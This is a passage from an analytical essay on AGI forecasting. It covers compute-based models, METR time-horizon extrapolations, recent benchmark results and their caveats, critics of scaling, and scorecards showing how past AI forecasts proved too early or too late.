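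1. Estimate how much computation a human brain performs.
2. Use biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative system with current methods. One anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. A far larger one is the computation that all of evolution performed to produce the brain.
3. Assign a probability to each anchor, since nobody knows which comparison is right.
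4. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce the amount of computing needed.
5. Estimate how much computing the largest project could buy each year, given prices and budgets.
6. For each year, add up the probability that the affordable amount is at least as large as the amount needed.

Suppose the training run needs a million times as much computing as anyone can afford, or about twenty doublings. If affordable computing doubles every two years and better algorithms halve the requirement every three years, the gap shrinks by five doublings every six years and closes in 24 years. If algorithms halve the requirement every year instead, the gap shrinks by nine doublings every six years and closes in about 13. These numbers are invented, but they show how a single input can move the date by more than a decade.

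The size of the gap is also uncertain. At the slower rate, a gap of ten doublings closes in 12 years and a gap of thirty in 36. The calculation therefore gives a probability for each year instead of a single date. The founders of AI could also have expressed their forecasts as probabilities, but they mostly didn't.

Cotra's 2020 model gave an 8% chance that the necessary computing would be available by 2030 and 46% by 2050. In 2022 she moved her median for transformative AI to 2040. Transformative AI also requires researchers to know how to organise that computing, a difficulty Claude Shannon raised in 1963. Cotra responds that training finds much of the structure by itself. This would make computing power a better guide than it was for hand-written programs, though it may still not be enough.

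The results also depend on who supplies the inputs. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters estimated some of the quantities that the model needs. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* put those estimates into the model and calculated about a 20% chance of having enough computing by 2050, less than half of Cotra's figure. This was close to the superforecasters' answer to a separate question, in which they gave AGI about a 21% chance by 2050. But researchers at 80,000 Hours noted that some of the superforecasters' estimates of computing growth soon proved wrong.

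### What the reviews found wrong

A review of Cotra's model on the blog Astral Codex Ten concluded that her figure for algorithmic progress was far too low. In the comments, someone who appears to be the review's author said that she had relied on the only study available at the time and rounded its result down, but that nearly everything else in the model was correct. The study's own figure was much too low, so rounding it up wouldn't have fixed the forecast. Correcting the figure makes AI arrive earlier, so this careful model erred in the opposite direction from Simon's prediction.

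Another participant suspected that social pressure had influenced the result. They argued that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted another input to keep a date that sounded reasonable. They pointed out that her 2022 update made about five changes that brought the forecast date closer, none of which simply raised that rate. She had also written that most of the changes came from thinking and talking with people, not from events.

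The changes show that the model left room for choices and that reasonable choices in 2020 could have given earlier dates, but not why Cotra made the ones she did. She published her update before ChatGPT appeared, so she wasn't just following the excitement about it. A third participant observed that guesses about a forecaster's motives are easy to make and often mislead.

Most people who argue from computing power no longer rely on biology. In the same discussion, one participant argued from "effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with improvements in algorithms. According to this argument, AI companies are on course to increase effective compute by 1,000 to 10,000 times by the end of the decade, so AI should improve about as much as it did over the previous three years, which would take it past human intelligence. The argument doesn't require guessing how the brain compares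 with a computer, but it works only if another improvement of that size is enough to do that, and it is hard to measure whether two improvements are about the same size.

All these calculations also depend on continued investment. A sceptic in the discussion warned that if the AI boom collapsed, chip makers might stop building factories and the supply of computing would grow much more slowly. Someone else thought that Google or other rich companies would hire the failed firms' researchers and buy their data centres, so the collapse would delay progress by only a year or two. When the AI Futures Project added supply constraints in its December 2025 model, its forecast dates moved later by about four years.

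### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

The other main method starts from what AI systems can do. METR, a research organisation that tests them, introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, March 2025). The researchers collect software tasks of different lengths and time skilled people doing them. They run an AI system on the same tasks and plot its success rate against the time people needed. The task length at which the system succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. A 16-hour horizon means that the system succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people 16 hours, however long the system itself takes.

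METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is about six doublings in 29 months, or one every five months. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

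Forecasters like this measure because it shows progress as a single line they can extend into the future. The founders of AI had no measured rate of progress to base their predictions on.

### From 16 hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours. To get there from 16 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 125. Since 2⁷ is 128, that takes almost exactly seven doublings, and the answer depends on how long each one lasts. Starting from March 2026, when METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, the calculation gives:

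| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time for seven doublings | Year-long tasks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 1.7 years | Late 2027 |
| 5 months | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 2.9 years | Early 2029 |
| 207 days | Kwa and colleagues' longer trend | 4.0 years | Early 2030 |

An error in the starting point matters less than the choice of trend. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 32 hours, one fewer doubling is needed, which moves the forecast date three to seven months earlier. METR also corrected its method that month, cutting recent readings by up to 20%. Starting 20% lower would move the date only one to two months later.

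The required success rate makes a bigger difference. Few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their projects. Todd reports that the horizon at an 80% success rate reached three hours in April 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours would take about 9.4 more doublings. If the 80% horizon doubles at the same rates, that would take 2.3 years at the fast rate and 5.3 at the slow one, so AI would be able to do year-long tasks between mid-2028 and the summer of 2031. Some jobs need success rates of 95% or 99%, which would take longer still.

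The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. AI could shorten the doubling time by speeding up AI research, or a shortage of chips, money or training data could lengthen it. Choosing between the trends involves a guess about this, because the 89-day figure uses only recent progress, while the 207-day figure includes years when progress was slower. In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the two, but progress followed the faster one.

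The projection also goes far beyond anything METR has measured. Going from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to 16 hours took about eight doublings, and the forecaster adds almost as many more in a range where METR considers its measurements unreliable. Checking the result would require paying skilled people to complete tasks that take them months.

### Why the end of the line might not be AGI

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would only give the date when AI systems reach a certain level of success at METR's software tasks. Programs are unusually easy to test because they either run correctly or don't. Much other work can't be checked this way, and a manager may not find out for years whether a hiring decision was good. Some jobs also involve physical work, as when a nurse has to move a patient as well as choose the treatment. A system with a one-year time horizon in software could therefore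 have a much shorter one in other work.

Long jobs can also require different abilities from short ones. Someone who spends a year on a project learns about the company, remembers what failed months earlier and changes the goal when customers want something else. A 16-hour task requires much less of this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median estimate is 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does in any white-collar role. A forecaster who considers that ability essential has to estimate its arrival separately, because extending the trend line for software tasks won't show when it will come.

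Broader measurements also show fast progress, but they use a lower standard. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from a US government list of occupations. In the second quarter of 2024, AI succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks that take people about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, it succeeded at more than 70%. If the trend continues, the success rate will be between 88% and 97% for most text-based tasks by 2030.

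Mertens and colleagues count work as successful if it is minimally sufficient, and they include only tasks that language models could plausibly do. Their results make it harder to argue that AI is improving only at programming. The results don't imply that AI will be able to do whole jobs by 2030, since jobs also include tasks the study left out, and someone has to connect the tasks.

Forecasters still have reason to consider the trends. In the Astral Codex Ten discussion, a defender of extrapolation cited Moore's law, American economic growth and the spread of solar panels as long-lasting trends. Another participant added that people who predict a trend will stop have a worse record than those who predict it will continue, even though every trend eventually ends. The defender suggested giving equal chances to progress slower than the trend, on it and faster than it, which would make AGI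 about 66% likely within five to ten years. But that estimate holds only if following the trend leads to AGI, which is the point in dispute.

Alexander's forecast allows for the possibility that this assumption is wrong. He argues from METR's trend that AI could pass the human level in the next few years, near the early end of his range. But he also thinks that AI could get stuck on memory and continuous learning, that a shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow progress more than he expects, or that he could be fundamentally mistaken. He therefore puts his median at 2034 and gives a 25% chance that AGI comes after 2045 or never.

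## Could current AI be another first step that does not lead to general intelligence?

Each of the famous early programs did one kind of task. The Logic Theorist proved theorems, and Arthur Samuel's program played checkers. A single language model can now write proofs, play unfamiliar games, translate and program. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives models an overall score based on many tests and separate scores for different fields. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score, 166, and the highest mathematics score, 170. In software engineering it scores 164, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra's abilities are uneven, but much less so than those of Deep Blue, which could do little except play chess.

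Early AI efforts failed partly because success at an impressive task didn't carry over to other work. The breadth of current systems removes that cause. The early methods also broke down on larger, messier problems and couldn't do what people find easy, and researchers lacked computing power and essential ideas.

### Hard tests that fall within months

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, the mathematics test that OpenAI paid for. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says the tier's problems can take experts weeks, and reports that GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, set a record by solving 13% of them. A later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of Astra gave the model's score as 98% in the text and 97.6% in the table, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out. On 12 September, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6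 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that Astra had solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch now considered the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models.

Those scores don't all come from the same version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so earlier models may have lost marks for correct answers. OpenAI also had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the older Tier 4 set and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the ones OpenAI hadn't seen. The difference could be due to chance, but leaked answers would have the opposite effect. Checking whether this access helped Astra would require the same comparison.

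ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from a very different test, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

An AI model's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize uses the same Standard harness for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, using features that the model's developer designed. Astra's scores varied with the harness and with how much reasoning its settings called for:

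| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness is the score to compare with those of other companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness was still about eight times Sol's, a huge improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much memory matters. The two settings kept Sol's reasoning and condensed its history. People remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so Astra's 99.9% is arguably the fairer score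 to compare with a human player's.

ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more moves than people even after learning to finish the games. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human players came from a group of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize hadn't selected for skill at puzzles.

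Astra also worked out for itself what matters in a problem, which Dreyfus thought the programs of 1965 couldn't do. Nobody tells the model what matters in ARC-AGI-3. In a separate experiment that let Astra write code, it made its own tools for a maze game with guards. It first wrote a route-finding program, then added combat rules, and then modelled the moving patrols.

### Has mathematics taken the place of chess?

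Many early researchers saw chess as the key to human thought, but ARC Prize said at the launch of its own test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. It doesn't call Astra AGI either, because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is much more open-ended. Mathematics also has clear criteria for success, since a computer can check whether a proof is valid.

Astra does much worse on problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 of the 652 open problems on a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures. They gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other models solved none.

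The drop from nearly 98% to 3% isn't necessarily another case of a method that works only on easy problems. Human mathematicians hadn't solved any of the 68 problems either, so failing at them doesn't put a machine below human level. The list also includes only problems that were still open in August 2026, after AI systems had solved some others.

A fixed list is useful because companies choose which successes to announce. Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that OpenAI published results on ten open problems, and that its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success. None of the ten was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a $1 million reward each. OpenAI has since claimed to have solved one of those, according to Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize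 problem*.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objects that announcements of AI breakthroughs lack a control, such as a test of whether an older model could do the same. An unreleased OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős, but a mathematician then got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. The disproof was therefore weak evidence that the new model was much better than the old one. But if the older model could have found it unaided, AI was already better at mathematics than most people had realised.

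Mathematicians also use these systems in their own work. Epoch found that the share of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. About 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some mathematicians may have become more willing to admit using AI, but these figures are still better evidence of practical value than a test score.

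### Two papers that AI agents wrote

Most research fields have no equivalent of Lean for checking whether an answer is right. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model learned from. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the findings.

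The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to the conference. The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

Neither engineering nor a lack of computing power was the problem. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost every fault in their computing setup on their own, although 9 of the 11 collaborators Kirgis and colleagues asked beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Neither agent spent half of its model budget.

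The agents lacked judgement. The personas agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak tests. They could ask another AI agent to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. The reviewer identified many of the flaws that human experts later considered most serious, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents gave all the flaws similar weight, added caveats to their claims and continued in the same direction.

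This is very close to Dreyfus's complaint that programs couldn't tell the essential from the accidental. Astra could do this in small games with fixed rules, but these agents failed to do it in a long project where success was much harder to recognise. Differences between the models may be part of the reason, because Astra is newer and wasn't in the experiment. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

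Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own answers in mind and knew that an AI had written the papers. The standard was also high, since the original authors had spent months on these questions and most people could never write a NeurIPS paper. So the result doesn't show that the agents were less capable than an ordinary person. It is more of a problem for forecasts that AI will soon take over AI research, which assume that researchers can hand over whole projects. OpenAI said in July that Sol had saved its staff several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in Sol's 81-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks.

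### Mitchell, Marcus and LeCun

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, applied the idea of the first-step fallacy to modern AI in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She argues that people wrongly treat narrow and general intelligence as points on one scale, and so see any success at a narrow task as progress toward general intelligence. She also warns that if researchers call a test "reading comprehension", people will conclude that a program with a high score comprehends what it reads. People could make the same mistake about a test with "AGI" in its name.

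The best reply to Mitchell is that the same basic method, training a large neural network and then training it further on particular kinds of problem, has now worked for translation, programming, mathematics and unfamiliar games. That suggests these tasks do lie on something like one scale. The evidence is much weaker for physical work. Mitchell doubts that intelligence can exist apart from a body, and *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) adds that human intelligence is social and collective. Both points may be right about people, but a machine could do a job without working the way people do. For most forecasts, what matters is whether it can do the job, and none of the tests above includes physical tasks such as lifting a patient or repairing a pipe.

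Gary Marcus's main technical objection, which he argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), is that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and badly on others. In an example he has used since the 1990s, a network that has learned to repeat even numbers written in binary fails on odd ones, because every number in its training ended in 0. Marcus wants to combine networks with explicit symbols and rules.

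Astra's two Erdős solutions count against this objection, since it had no published solution to copy. Marcus could answer that companies can train a model on huge numbers of similar proofs and puzzles, so a new problem may closely resemble ones the model has already seen. While playing the ARC games, Astra also made up a compact symbolic shorthand to record objects, rules and plans. If that counts as the combination Marcus wanted, he was right that networks needed it, but nobody had to build it in by hand.

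Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doesn't think that making language models larger will be enough, and he thinks the field needs a different design. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argues that an intelligent machine needs a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions the machine might take. The machine should learn this model mostly by observing the world, as infants do.

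LeCun has also argued in talks that errors accumulate. If a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each word and can never recover, its chance of getting through *n* words correctly is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 37% for 1,000 words and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 words.

The calculation is correct, but current models can recover from some errors. One of the research agents got a result that seemed to overturn its paper, checked the statistics and found a mistake. Models also complete software tasks that take people many hours, which they could hardly do if they never recovered. The agents were much worse at noticing that a whole project was heading in the wrong direction, so LeCun's argument may still hold if it is applied to large decisions rather than single words. As for world models, ARC Prize credits Astra with building them for its games. That is a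 good reply for games with simple, fixed rules, but not yet for settings such as kitchens or hospital wards.

### Steady work and new ideas

If the sceptics are right, AGI needs at least one idea that nobody has had yet. Armstrong and Sotala argue that such ideas are much harder to forecast than grind, or steady work, which is fairly predictable even when it is creative. Video games often come out late, but the announced dates are rarely absurd, because studios get enough feedback to make reasonable guesses. Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, was predictable because the efforts of many engineers averaged out.

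The timing of insights doesn't average out in this way. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and they at least know exactly what they have to prove. Nobody knows which ideas AGI still requires, if any.

The arrival of AGI is much harder to date if it depends on one new idea than if it depends on many small improvements. Suppose it needs 1,000 small improvements, which researchers make at random times but at an average of 100 a year. The work would take about ten years, with an 80% chance of taking between 9.6 and 10.4. Now suppose it needs a single new idea that is equally likely to occur to someone at any moment, with an average wait of ten years. There would be an 80% chance of the idea taking between about 1 and 23 years. A forecaster could also measure the rate of improvements by counting past ones, but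 would have to guess the average wait for the idea.

Armstrong and Sotala therefore object to "Moore's law hence AI" forecasts, which calculate when computers will match some property of the brain and give that as the date for AI. Such a date is justified only if the forecaster has shown that no new ideas are needed, and many skip that step. Anyone who extends today's trends in computing power or time horizons to a date for AGI also has to show this.

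In practice the two kinds of progress overlap. Moore's law depended on inventions, and the trend continued because many engineers were looking for them at once. There might also be several ideas that would each be enough for AGI. If there were five, each with an independent average wait of ten years, the first would arrive after two years on average. Armstrong and Sotala accept that having alternatives would help, but want good grounds for believing they exist.

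Steady work on training can also give AI an ability it lacks. The AI reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment mostly rejected the agents' papers, as the human experts did. If they can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use their verdicts to train agents with better judgement. But both papers were bad, so the reviewers may simply reject most papers, whatever their quality. Testing them on a mixture of strong and weak papers would help to settle this, and would cost much less than another six-day experiment.

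Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training and the same data, working in the same organisations, often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. One would expect this if they disagree about how many ideas are still missing, because no current trend measures that number.

### The claim that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026) that current language models are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They point out that no individual can do every such task, and that people judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, without examining their brains.

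According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence for general intelligence. The first is adequate conversation of the kind the Turing test requires. The second includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two levels, and that this is more evidence than anyone asks of a person.

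In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough table of prepared answers could pass any typed test without being at all intelligent, so how a system produces its answers matters as well as what they are. This is a serious objection to calling the models intelligent, but a much weaker one to predictions like Simon's, which were about the work that machines could do.

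Daniel Story's objection matters more for forecasts. He complained that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. If the definition can drop the tasks that machines find hardest, machines will meet it sooner without having improved.

Will Conner thought they had dealt too quickly with agency, the ability to form and pursue one's own goals. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which only had to answer questions accurately to count as intelligent. Accurate answers may be enough for intelligence, but an oracle that can't manage a research project wouldn't fulfil most forecasts about automating research or jobs.

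If we accept the claim that AGI had arrived by early 2026, some old forecasts look much better. The 32% of Michie's respondents who chose fifty years in 1972 would have been only about four years too early, though Simon's and Minsky's deadlines would still have been decades too early. Shane Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 would already look sensible.

The claim would not affect forecasts for more demanding targets, such as high-level machine intelligence, because Chen and colleagues don't say that machines can already do every task better and more cheaply than people. Anyone who uses their lower standard to show that recent forecasters were right about AGI has to judge the old forecasts by the same standard. Meeting that standard also wouldn't prove that machines will soon be able to do all human work.

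## Have recent AI forecasts been too early or too late?

Unless AGI already exists, every forecast of its date is either wrong or still open. But forecasters have also made hundreds of narrower predictions about AI, and the outcomes of many are now known. These include predictions of when a machine will first do a particular task, how much AI companies will earn, and what the best model will score on a benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing AI systems.

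| Who forecast | What | How far ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | 172 statements about 2009 | Ten years | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
| 352 AI researchers, 2016 | Dates for 32 milestones | A few years to fifty | By 2023, six too early and six too late |
| AI researchers, 2022 | The same milestones | A few years to fifteen | By 2023, nine too late and none too early |
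| Metaculus users, from 2019 | Benchmarks, computing power, numbers of papers, economic measures | Six months to over six years | Benchmarks too low, computing power and papers too high |
| Superforecasters, 2021 | Two benchmarks | One year | Much too low |
| 169 experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Three benchmarks and a mathematics olympiad | Up to three years | Too low or too late |
| 421 volunteers, end of 2024 | Benchmarks, risks, revenue, public concern | One year | Benchmarks mostly close or too low, revenue much too low, concern too high |
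| Standing panel of experts | A coding benchmark | To 2026 and 2030 | Too low |
| Writers of *AI 2027*, 2025 | Events of 2025 | Under a year | Progress at about 65% to 75% of the predicted pace |

### What researchers expected of their own field

In 2016 Katja Grace asked AI researchers when machines would reach milestones such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the results, noted that the researchers expected many of these milestones within ten years, so the outcomes would show how reliable individual experts were.

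In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the researchers' median dates with what had happened by 2023. He counted six milestones that they had predicted too early and six too late. His table seems to contain at least seven that they predicted too early, but this hardly changes the picture. The researchers had also given a year by which each milestone was 90% likely, and only one milestone, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, missed it. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and by Alexander's grading it did.

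The second round of forecasts was much less accurate. Grace put the same questions to a mostly new group in the summer of 2022. By the time Alexander graded their answers, nine milestones had happened, all earlier than the median forecast. Eight came before the year by which the researchers had given them even a 10% chance of happening. Three had happened before the survey began, including a program's victory over professional poker players in 2019, which the researchers forecast for 2027. Questions about things that already existed may have confused people, but that can't explain the errors on the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed, which the researchers had put four to ten years away.

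Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as five to ten for a task of medium difficulty, regardless of when they were asked. Six years passed between the surveys, and the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because many medium tasks did take about six years. The researchers were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would do first. In the 2022 survey, the correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

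The even score from 2016 also combines two opposite errors. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, points out that progress in games and robotics was slower than the researchers expected, while progress in language and programming was faster.

Assessments that stop in 2023 leave out what may be the largest errors. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2037. An OpenAI model has since disproved an Erdős conjecture, which suggests that both dates were much too late.

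### Tournaments

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for good forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the users' combined forecasts neither overestimated nor underestimated progress. They underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, though this could be chance.

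Prieto doubts that all of these measures are closely related to AI. One covered the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The benchmark errors are therefore better evidence about AI than the errors in the other direction.

The Metaculus ranges were also often too narrow. If forecasts are well calibrated, the true value should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. On these questions, it fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th. The users' forecasts beat an even spread of probability about 70% of the time, but their average score was only 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. AI may be harder to forecast than most topics on Metaculus, or users may have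 forecast these questions less carefully.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in 2021 in which superforecasters predicted the best AI model's scores on two benchmarks in June 2022. According to Planned Obsolescence, they expected 57% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and the best model scored 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower. But in mid-2022 he made new forecasts for the following summer, and both results fell near the middle of his ranges.

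Other forecasters were slower to adjust. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022, and its 169 participants could change their answers until the end of October, well after the surprise on MATH. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have results so far. Four were about AI progress: MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY, and gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. On average, superforecasters gave these outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field gave them 24.6%. For the olympiad, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

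The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain these errors. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The four AI errors aren't independent, though, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have gotten all four results wrong.

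### The forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly followers of a website called AI Digest, forecast what would happen in AI over the next year. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were much more hopeful about progress than most researchers. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
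|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 = human experts' level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
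| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their largest error was on revenue, which even these enthusiasts put at about half its actual level. This was partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But the outdated figure doesn't explain the whole error, because many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

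Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. OpenAI sets these ratings itself, so this was partly a forecast of company policy. But many respondents expected models to give non-experts less help with such weapons than OpenAI later judged possible.

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel did much worse at forecasting AI scores on a benchmark called LiveCodeBench Pro. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems after the survey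 closed, which matched the 2030 forecast before the 2026 deadline. The problems change over time and later sets may be harder, but the institute says the result for 2026 will be at least 33%.

Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, concludes that people who were already expecting powerful AI more than a decade ago deserve more trust than he once gave them. Two forecasters from that community, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, came 3rd and 14th among the 421. Another, Leopold Aschenbrenner, projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews expects $650 billion to $700 billion. These are good results for the three forecasters, but they are weaker evidence about the community because Matthews chose its successes in hindsight. He also works for the grant-maker for which Cotra wrote her forecasting model. He does mention a counterexample,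 the Extropians, a group of futurists whose predictions went badly wrong.

### Forecasts that came too early

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, counting a statement as true if it came true by 2011. The volunteers rated 27% of the statements true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false, and couldn't classify the rest. Kurzweil mostly predicted that some technology would exist or be in common use, so most of his wrong predictions were probably too early.

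Armstrong and colleagues find 42% impressive for predictions this specific. They are less impressed by reviews that Kurzweil commissioned, one of which credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108. Kurzweil can't learn much from his misses if he counts so many of them as hits.

Elon Musk's forecast for driverless cars was too early. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in June 2025, in a small service in Austin with a safety monitor in each car. Its rival Waymo had opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, so the technology worked in one place years before it spread to others.

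In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the Turing Award, said people should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later hospitals still needed radiologists. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis and got the timing wrong. The distinction is fair, but his advice was to stop training people for the whole job.

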